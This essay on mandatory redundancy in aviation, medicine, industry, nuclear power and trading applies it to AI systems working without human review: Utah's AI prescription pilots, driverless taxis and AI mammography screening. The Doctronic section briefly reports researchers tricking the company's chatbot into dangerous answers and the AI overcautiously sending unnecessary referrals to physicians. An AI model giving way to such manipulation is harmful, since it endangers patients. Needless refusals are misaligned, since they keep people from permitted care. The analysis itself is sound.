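Some safety rules require a second protection no matter how good the first one's record is. Airliner designers may not let the failure of a single part cause a crash, even if that part is expected to fail only once in ten billion hours. US stockbrokers must check every order before it reaches an exchange, including orders from customers who have never made a mistake. Regulators do grant exceptions when the applicant has provided the second protection in another form, but they seldom grant them because a failure rate is low.

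### One failure must not crash an airliner

Under the current US rule for airliner systems, 14 CFR 25.1309, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and "must not result from a single failure" (FAA, *System Safety Assessments*, 2024). A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The European rule, CS 25.1309, sets the same two conditions. The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines "extremely improbable" as about one failure in a billion flight hours or less.

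Suppose a valve would cause a crash if it broke, and its maker calculates a failure rate of one in ten billion hours. That rate is ten times lower than the first condition allows, but the valve still fails the second condition, because designers must assume that any single part fails during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and show that the aircraft survives.

One reason for the second condition is that nobody can test the maker's claim of one failure in ten billion hours. By the rule of three, a test would need 30 billion hours without a failure. If the designer instead fits two valves that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and either can keep the aircraft flying, the chance that both fail in the same one-hour flight is also one in ten billion. But 300,000 hours of use would be enough to check each valve's failure rate.

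The calculation may also be wrong. If there is a 1% chance that the maker has overlooked something and the valve actually fails once in a million hours, the expected failure rate is about one in 100 million hours, ten times the permitted rate. A lower calculated failure rate would hardly change this, because nearly all the risk comes from the possible mistake. The FAA warns that data on component failures are typically too imprecise for accurate estimates, and that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable.

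The weak point of using two valves is the assumption that they fail independently. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. The shared causes it lists include mistakes in requirements, design and maintenance. Two copies of the same AI model would presumably not count as independent if one misleading input could make both fail.

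A backup may also have been broken for months without anyone noticing. Since 2024, the US rule has specifically covered catastrophes caused by two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The designer must show that further protection is impractical, and that once the hidden failure has happened, the chance of a crash is still no more than about 1 in 100,000 per hour. The combined probability of the hidden failures can't exceed 1 in 1,000. An operator who removed a backup would always be flying in a condition that the rule allows only as a rare failure.

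The rule depends on the designer recognising which failures are catastrophic. Boeing assessed a false activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software as less than catastrophic, largely because it expected pilots to respond within seconds. That assessment allowed Boeing to let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time. False sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died. Congress has since told the FAA to make manufacturers document how quickly they expect pilots to respond, and the FAA's 2024 guidance follows that instruction.

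### The FAA's exceptions

An applicant doesn't have to protect against a single failure if any experienced person would agree that it could not happen. The applicant has to argue this from the physics of the part and can't use probabilities.

The FAA left jammed flight controls out of the two conditions because designers can't calculate useful probabilities for jams. Designers must instead assume that a control has jammed and show that the aircraft can still land. Wings fall under separate structural rules, which require them to tolerate damage because an aircraft can't have a backup wing.

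The FAA has accepted reliability evidence in place of one safeguard. Thrust reversers direct an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing, and one that opens in flight can make the aircraft uncontrollable. The old rule required manufacturers to show that the pilots could still fly the aircraft if this happened. The 2024 version lets them show instead that the reverser meets both conditions in 25.1309, on the assumption that opening in flight would be catastrophic. The FAA had accepted this "reliability option" for many designs before it changed the rule.

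A consultancy, Air Tech Consulting, objected that reversers had opened in flight three times in the past year. The FAA replied that none had, and that in each case either a sensor had given a false warning or the first lock had failed and the second had held. That is a good defence of the reliability option, but only because the option still requires a second lock, however reliable the first is.

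### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which built the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, trusted a number much like the one for the imaginary valve (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target. This beam was about a hundred times stronger than the one used for electron treatment, so the patient received a massive overdose if it came on without the target in place.

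An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, but it excluded remaining software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients are known to have received massive overdoses, and several died. Two of the accidents happened in Tyler, Texas, when an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. If she finished within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the software missed part of the change and fired the strong beam with the turntable in the electron position.

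A different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The software checked the turntable only when a stored number was not zero. It added one to this number on each pass, but the number could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. An operator who pressed a button at exactly that moment could start the beam with the turntable in the wrong place.

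The Therac-20 contained the same error that caused the Tyler accidents. A physicist in Chicago noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses when students typed in unusual settings. The interlocks had been stopping the beam, so the error had caused no injuries and nobody had found it.

AECL had therefore misread the good safety record of its older machines. That record reflected the software and the interlocks together, like a test of the AI clerk that counts only the wrong approvals its safeguard misses. If AECL had recorded how often the interlocks stopped the beam, it might have found the software error before removing them. After the accidents, it added independent hardware protection to the Therac-25.

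### How much redundancy a factory needs

In industry, systems that must provide more protection are generally required to have more redundancy. Two international standards set the requirements, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for plants such as refineries. Both use four safety integrity levels. The table gives IEC 61511's requirements for a system that acts only occasionally, such as one that shuts off the flow into a tank when the pressure gets too high.

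| Integrity level | Permitted failure rate per demand | Faults the equipment must survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2 |

A shut-off valve that fails once in 5,000 demands has a low enough failure rate for level 3. But level 3 equipment must also survive one fault, so the plant needs a second valve that can stop the flow on its own, however reliable the first one is. The reason is much the same as in aviation. An engineer can easily leave something out of the failure-rate calculation or use data from a cleaner plant.

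Good field data can reduce the redundancy required, within limits. IEC 61508 offers two routes for setting the requirement. Under Route 1H, it depends on the share of a device's failures that are harmless or detected by its own diagnostics. If that share is 75% for a pressure sensor containing a microprocessor, the sensor can reach only level 1 without a backup. Under Route 2H, the sensor's maker can instead use records from similar equipment in similar conditions. If these support the required failure rate with at least 90% confidence, one sensor may be enough for level 2, but level 3 still requires a second sensor and level 4 a third.

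Under Route 2H, IEC 61508 also lets designers of simple equipment use less redundancy than it otherwise requires if they can show that the extra parts would introduce failures and make the plant less safe overall.

The standards are stricter about a plant's ordinary control system, which keeps temperatures and pressures steady. Unless engineers build and manage it as a safety system, they can't assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). They also can't claim that it reduces the risk from another failure by more than a factor of ten. These limits would apply even to a control system that had run for 40 years without a dangerous failure.

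This limit makes sense even for a good control system. Plant staff often adjust its settings, update its software or switch it to manual, so last year's record may not describe the current system. An operator who wants more credit has to control such changes as strictly as the standards require for a safety system. The same would presumably apply to an AI model that ran a refinery.

### Salem's reactor trip

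A reactor's automatic shutdown system, or trip, drops control rods into the core. At Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey, opening either of two circuit breakers was enough to release the rods. On 22 February 1983, and again on 25 February, both breakers stayed closed when signalled to open. Operators shut down the reactor by hand each time, and realised only after the second failure that the automatic trip had also failed on the 22nd. Two double failures within four days are strong evidence of a common cause. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes them to excessive wear, caused by improper maintenance, in the relays that should have opened the breakers.

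The nuclear industry and its regulator had already argued for years about how likely such a failure was. In a letter about Salem, the NRC recalled that its staff had recognised "substantial uncertainties" in the industry's various estimates. Before there was a rule on the subject, NRC staff had estimated that a failed trip could have serious consequences about once in 5,000 reactor-years. They wanted no more than one unacceptable event in a million reactor-years. They doubted that plants could make the disturbances that require a trip rare enough, and nobody had proposed a completely acceptable second shutdown system, so they recommended equipment that would limit the damage if the trip failed.

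The NRC's rule 10 CFR 50.62, adopted in June 1984, requires every pressurized-water reactor to have equipment "that is diverse from the reactor trip system", however reliable that system is (eCFR). If the trip system fails to shut down the reactor, this equipment must automatically stop the turbine and start an auxiliary supply of water to the steam generators. Stopping the turbine conserves the water already in the steam generators, and the auxiliary supply keeps carrying heat away while operators find another way to shut down the reactor. The diversity requirement applies only from the sensor's output onwards, so both systems may still depend on the same sensor.

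The rule had critics on both sides. In a comment on the NRC's report about Salem, one critic pointed out that the cause had been poor maintenance and management, and asked how an extra shutdown system would "match the problem". The question is fair, because a plant that neglects one system may neglect two. But different equipment would not contain the same relays, so one missed maintenance task would be less likely to disable both systems. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* criticises the rule for coming too late, after other measures had already reduced the danger. If so, the rule may have prevented fewer accidents than its supporters hoped.

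### NuScale's exemption

The NRC later exempted the NuScale small reactor from the part of 10 CFR 50.62 that requires separate equipment to stop the turbine. The rule's auxiliary feedwater requirement didn't suit the design either, because the reactor has no such system and removes leftover heat by natural circulation.

NuScale's protection system uses field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure for a particular task. Each half of the system uses a different type of FPGA, so a fault in one type should not stop both halves from working. With this design, NuScale's case did not rest on a low failure rate for one trip system. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the equipment against criteria that included diversity and defence in depth.

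The exemption therefore allowed NuScale to leave out a separate device because the main system already contained two different ones. This satisfies the rule's purpose reasonably well, though a mistake in the written requirements could still affect both. An AI developer could make a similar argument for an agent with two independent checks, but not for an agent with one check that had never failed.

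NuScale also asked the NRC to approve control-room staffing requirements specific to its design. The NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) explains that the usual rule requires a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled unit. A NuScale building can hold 12 reactor modules, so it would need 12 such operators under that rule.

### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to let one pilot fly a large airliner during the cruise while the other sleeps. They argue that today's automation makes this possible. EASA requires the arrangement to be as safe as flying with two pilots.

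Rutten, Zon and Roelen's *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025), a study for EASA, concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The findings are the researchers' own and don't bind EASA. According to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), the project reached a similar conclusion about flying with only one pilot in the crew, at least with current cockpits.

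The evidence was weakest on three tasks. The first was noticing that the pilot is ill. Sudden, complete incapacitation is rare, with a probability of around one in a million among older airline pilots, but a pilot can also become confused or drowsy. A colleague may notice sweating, closing eyes or a strange instruction to the autopilot, and can ask what is wrong. In one simulation, colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to detect a problem. Rutten et al. found no cameras, heart monitors or other devices that matched a second pilot's accuracy.

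A second pilot also catches mistakes. In a simulator test, a pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only when the other pilot returned. Software might check predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues identified nothing that could check every decision.

Waking the second pilot doesn't restore the safeguard immediately either, because people think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. In one simulator experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. This result is mildly encouraging, but few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. In another experiment, most pilots had trouble following a procedure that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time.

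Another problem was that the study assumed one pilot would be resting or recovering for 150 minutes, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

The manufacturers may have answers to some of these problems, but they didn't give the researchers details of systems meant to help the two pilots hand over control, so the researchers couldn't judge how well those systems would work. The study therefore didn't show that the idea is safe enough, though it didn't prove that it is dangerous either. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA has postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030.

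Existing rules already let one pilot be alone at the controls for shorter periods, while the other takes a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The flying pilot can wake the resting one at any time, so controlled rest weakens the safeguard of a second pilot without removing it.

### Orders on the stock market

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, which ended "naked access". Some brokers had been letting trusted customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any check. A broker must now have automatic controls that block an order if it would exceed the customer's credit limit, has an implausible price or size, or appears to duplicate another order.

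Even a customer good enough to earn a higher credit limit must still have its orders checked. The broker must generally control the check, so a customer can't replace it with a certificate for its own trading software. The SEC was concerned that a faulty program can send thousands of orders before a person reacts, and that the losses may fall on the broker and other traders. Brokers that only pass orders from one exchange to another are exempt from most of the rule, since another broker should already have checked those orders, but they must still block obvious errors.

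A good record can quickly stop mattering, as it did for the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Its engineers had installed new software on seven of eight servers, but the eighth still contained old code, which the update accidentally reactivated. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million.

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight incurred its losses. The SEC found that Knight's controls were inadequate and fined it $12 million. Requiring a safeguard doesn't guarantee that it works, but Knight's losses were a reason to improve its controls, not to excuse experienced firms from having them.

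### Do these rules cost too much?

A critic could reasonably call a fixed rule wasteful. Suppose 1,000 aircraft fly 50,000 hours each, and each has the valve that should fail once in ten billion hours. If that failure rate is right, the expected number of crashes over the life of the fleet is 0.005. At $2 billion a crash, a perfect backup would save an expected $10 million, or $10,000 an aircraft.

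Suppose there is a 1% chance that the valve really fails once in a million hours, and that regulators would ground the fleet after two crashes. The backup is then worth about $50,000 per aircraft. If that chance is 10% instead, the backup is worth about $400,000. A backup that costs $100,000 is therefore worth buying only in the second case. Regulators can rarely tell which case they are in, which is the best argument for a fixed rule.

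The argument is weaker when a mistake would do little damage or the operator could easily correct it, so none of these rules would make sense for an office's refund clerk. It is also weaker when the backup creates dangers of its own, a case for which IEC 61508 makes an exception.

The burden of the safeguard also matters. An automatic check on a stock order takes a fraction of a second, so the SEC can require one from everybody without much loss. A second pilot costs far more, and manufacturers will keep asking whether every hour of a long flight needs one. But Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit from letting one pilot sleep unless regulators also changed the limits on working hours, while airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training.

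## Where has AI been allowed to work without a human check, and on what evidence?

Regulators let driverless taxis carry passengers in several US cities, and in a Swedish trial AI replaced the second of two radiologists for most breast scans. Seven months into Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, doctors were still approving every renewal, although the pilot became known for letting AI renew prescriptions without a doctor. The Swedish trial provides the best evidence of the three because it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without the change. Most of the evidence on driverless cars came after companies had removed the driver.

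### What Utah agreed to

Doctronic, a health technology company, has an AI that questions patients and decides whether to renew a prescription a clinician wrote. Utah normally reserves that decision for licensed professionals. Under a "regulatory mitigation agreement", the state can stop enforcing such a rule against one company for a limited time, in return for safety measures and monthly reports. Federal law technically doesn't allow AI prescribing either, but the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

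The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. They reduce human review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the prescription goes to a pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
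3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Two press accounts of Utah's AI prescription pilot differ from the pilot's agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, says that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement sets the number at 250 patients across all classes. Its drug list has at least nine classes, so the press version would have meant at least 2,250 advance reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires them to check every case. The state's office for AI policy can amend the plan in writing, so the numbers could change, but its April 2026 letter still described a second phase in which a clinician reviews each prescription soon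 after it is issued.

The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but sets no numerical pass mark for moving to the next phase. One measure, the share of requests that the AI approves, is hard to interpret as a sign of safety because a careless system would approve more.

A perfect result would also have left much doubt. By the rule of three, 250 cases without an error would show only that the error rate is below 1.2%, and another 1,000 error-free cases would lower that limit to 0.24%. At that rate, if the service later handled 10,000 renewals a month, it could still get 24 wrong every month. The drug list has about 190 entries, so 1,250 patients would average only six or seven cases per drug, too few to reveal most mistakes specific to one drug.

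In the third phase, reviewers would be slow to detect a decline in the AI's accuracy. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 1% were wrong, a 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one error. Dodge's factory plan returns to full inspection as soon as an inspector finds a defect, but Doctronic's agreement has no such trigger, so the state would have to decide to step in.

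The exemption is from a physician's approval, and other protections would remain in every phase. Patients must prove their identity and photograph their medicine, and the AI checks a national database of prescriptions. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI, and either they or the patient can send it to a physician. A second AI model also reviews the conversations.

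### The first results

Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was its own study of 500 urgent-care cases. The AI's treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81%. Urgent care also differs from deciding whether to renew a 90-day supply of blood-pressure tablets for someone who has taken them for years.

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of real use. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the rest to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed those cases. In 97% of cases, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate.

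The AI's score rose from 91% to 97% partly because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, which could raise the score but never lower it. A fairer check would also have sent a second physician some of the cases the first had approved. Most of the disputed renewals may still have been fine, since doctors often disagree about how much information they need.

The sample was small. If it contained 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and both physicians would have questioned about 5 of them. With so few cases, the true rate of renewals that both physicians would question could be nearly 6%. Fierce Healthcare adds that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent review.

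The physicians also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new kidney problem, the physician might not know about it either, and the two would agree on a wrong answer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledges in a memo that the prescription database shows which drugs a patient collected but not recent blood tests, new diagnoses or doctors' notes. The office adds that this gap matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

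The memo argues in defence that ordinary renewals often rely on no better information. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. This is a fair reason not to compare the AI with an ideal doctor. But the memo also says that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may remember their history, neither of which the AI can reproduce.

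The AI was sometimes too cautious. Physicians thought 31% of its referrals to them were unnecessary, or about 9% of all requests. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more requests. The state said it wasn't in a hurry, which seems wise, because the existing results would be weaker evidence about the adjusted system.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had used a published risk scale to rate its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. These results are encouraging, but a physician was still approving every prescription renewal.

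### Should Utah have stopped?

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned about it only after it had started. They argued that each refill needs clinical judgement because a patient's dose or other drugs may need to change. They also argued that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may spend months or years on treatment that no longer suits them.

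The state refused to suspend the pilot immediately in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that it could change or cancel the pilot if the results were poor. These were good reasons not to suspend the pilot immediately, but a weaker answer to the board's concern about what would happen once physicians stopped approving renewals in advance. The state promised that the AI would have to be "deemed safe" but didn't say how safe.

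Critics had also complained that the state had little evidence before launch and no plan for an independent evaluation. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that an expiring prescription gives doctors a reason to see a patient and check for other problems. An AI that renewed every prescription correctly would still remove that opportunity.

Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that security researchers manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into giving dangerous answers, but didn't test the version Utah supervises. The state replied that its guardrails greatly limited the danger to typical users, and that hard stops prevented the release of controlled substances. The hard stops are the stronger part of this reply, because the claim about typical users doesn't cover attackers.

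The state's memo of May 2026 proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. The AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding before renewing some blood thinners, and refer any worrying answer to a physician. The memo also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company couldn't be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

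By November, Utah had dropped two drugs from its pilot but kept the pilot running, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). In the last detailed account of the pilot's progress, from about seven months in, physicians were still checking every renewal in advance. Utah had planned an exemption from this check and begun collecting evidence for it, but hadn't yet reported using it.

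### Utah starts to set pass marks

Utah's later agreements are more specific. Legion, a company that renews psychiatric medicines, must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both have been below the 98% threshold, although agreement may be measured differently in the two pilots.

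Legion could meet these thresholds even if its true disagreement rate were higher than they suggest. It could pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250, which would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.6%. Nine disagreements in the next 1,000 would be consistent with a rate of up to about 1.6%. Some disagreements may be harmless, so these figures aren't estimates of how many patients would be harmed. A better test would set separate limits for harmless and dangerous disagreements.

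Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes an agreement that reduces physician review in stages for Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne creams. Physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement and must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient who shouldn't receive the drug.

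The second condition covers the more dangerous mistakes, but 100 patients may provide little evidence about them. If 10 of the 100 shouldn't receive the drug and the AI catches all 10, it could still miss up to 26% of such patients in the long run. Utah can tolerate more doubt here than with heart medicines, since the most likely side effects of an acne cream are redness and peeling.

Another new pilot, August AI, will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. It starts with lower-risk drugs, and the state has added outside evaluation and clearer rules on liability, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. August AI needs written approval before it can reduce human oversight.

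A draft law that Utah published in November 2026 would restrict these arrangements further. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a clinician's review would count as meaningful only if the clinician judges the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect. Review wouldn't count if the clinician checked only a sample, checked outputs afterwards, or had too many cases to judge properly. Doctronic's second and third phases would therefore count as working without meaningful review, which the draft allows only under a temporary agreement with the state.

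The draft would also treat whoever controls such a system, including its developer, as a health care provider whom patients could sue for malpractice. A premature exemption would then be more expensive for the company that benefits from it.

### Removing the safety driver in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles also lets companies remove human supervision in steps. The first permit allows a company to test its cars with a trained safety driver who can take over. A second permit allows tests with nobody at the wheel. For this permit, the company must keep a communication link to the car, give the police a plan for dealing with it, and certify that the car can handle its operating conditions without a driver. A third permit allows public use. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

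The DMV reviews the applications, but much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. For the third permit, a company describes its tests and certifies that it considers its cars safe for public roads. The rules set no maximum crash rate.

The DMV's April 2025 proposal, which preceded the 2026 rules, added minimum test distances. A company would have to drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver before applying to test without one, and another 50,000 without one before applying for public use. For heavy trucks, each figure was 500,000 miles. Tests of this length can identify a bad system but can't establish that a system is better than a human driver. Even 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the car crashes less often than about once every 17,000 miles, and the US has roughly one police-reported crash for every 500,000 miles driven.

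Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With no deaths and 95% confidence, the required distance is:

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to show that their death rate is below a given limit. To measure the rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles. At the death rate for human drivers, about 96 people would die over that distance.

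Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they happen more often. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system's rate is no higher. Airline regulators took the same approach when they counted single engine shutdowns. It works for cars if a system that causes fewer injuries also causes fewer deaths, which is likely but not certain.

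### Waymo's evidence, before and after

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the US, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. That month, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reported on just over 6.1 million miles of driving, nearly all with a safety driver. Waymo's cars had 18 collisions or other contacts, most of them minor. Waymo also simulated what would have happened each time a safety driver took over if the driver had not done so, and found 29 more contacts.

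Counting only the 18 real contacts would have missed more than 60% of the total. The method depends on the simulation correctly predicting how other drivers would have reacted, but it is a good way to estimate, before removing a human check, what that check has been preventing.

Driving 6.1 million miles without a death would have shown only that the death rate was below about 49 per 100 million miles, which is about 45 times the human rate. Waymo therefore relied on simulations, closed-course tests and engineering analysis as well as road statistics when it decided to remove the driver.

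The statistical evidence is much stronger now. In the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel with those of human drivers. They reported 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. This estimate is based on few crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 39% to 99%, but even 39% would be a large improvement.

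For a fair comparison, Kusano and colleagues used human crashes from the same cities and kinds of street, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also adjusted for minor injury crashes not reported to the police. They counted Waymo's crashes whether or not its car was to blame, which makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo. But many of the researchers work for Waymo, and the results are averaged over several versions of its software.

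By September 2025, Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles and about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries. This is still less than half of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. Even with no deaths, it would only show that the death rate is below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, which is more than twice the human rate. The record also includes a death from January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The Waymo didn't cause that crash, so a test that required no deaths would be a poor measure of its driving.

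A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Reports from a school district revealed the problem, which injury statistics would not have shown because no child was hurt.

Waymo removed the driver but kept other protections. Its cars have backup steering and braking, a second computer that can stop the car, and a separate collision-avoidance system. They drive only in areas that Waymo has mapped. In unclear situations, a car can send questions to a remote worker, who answers them but doesn't normally steer.

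Remote help also has limits. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights failed across much of the city, and remote workers couldn't keep up with the requests for confirmation from driverless cars. Some cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. This was a common-cause failure, because the power cut both increased the cars' uncertainty and slowed the human help, though stopping limited the harm.

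California has shown that it can quickly require safety drivers again. In October 2023, another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as a safety measure after the collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, but still let it test with safety drivers. The DMV said that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology and had not at first shown it the footage of the dragging. A regulator that relies on a company's reports may not know when to withdraw an exemption.

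### Why the Uber car's brakes were off

In March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with factory-installed automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever the computer was driving.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained in its 2019 report on the crash why Uber had turned off Volvo's working safeguard. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Uber had not shown that its own system was reliable enough to make Volvo's unnecessary.

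Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also added a one-second delay before any hard braking, to stop the car from reacting to false alarms. That left 0.2 seconds, which was too little to avoid the collision, and the software wasn't designed to brake as hard as possible merely to make a collision less severe.

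This left the safety driver as the main protection. She was looking at her phone, and had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. A few months earlier, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention most directly, but also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly and for failing to guard against the complacency that people tend to develop when supervising automation.

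Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour before hitting her in the other three. These are the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that the braking would probably have saved her life. It had been turned off because it conflicted with Uber's radar. After the crash, Uber changed the radar's frequency so that the braking could stay on, and put a second person back in its cars.

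### One radiologist instead of two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI could decide which scans need both of them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual two readings or a new procedure in which the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans.

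The change cut the number of readings by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. Screening also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. That alone doesn't prove the new procedure was better, because some small cancers would never have caused harm. The main test was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. Some of these grow quickly between scans, and some are visible on the earlier scan but the readers miss them.

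The researchers decided in advance that the new procedure would count as no worse if the trial could rule out a rate of interval cancers more than 20% above the usual one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The top of that interval is below 1.20, so the procedure narrowly passed. The trial doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers, and it can't rule out an increase of up to 18%, or about 3 more per 10,000 women. Whether a 20% margin was strict enough is a matter of judgement. The larger number of cancers found at screening makes a real increase less likely. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly given a clear result.

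The trial's great strength is that it tested the exemption itself, so nobody had to assume that the AI and the radiologist made different mistakes. If a low AI score made radiologists less careful, the effect would have shown up in the rate of interval cancers. Random assignment also avoids most of the adjustments Waymo's researchers had to make for differences in streets and drivers.

The result doesn't extend to screening without radiologists, since at least one still read every scan. It also comes from only one AI product at a few Swedish sites with fairly experienced radiologists. A clinic with different equipment, or a later version of the AI, would need its own evidence.

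### How the four cases compare

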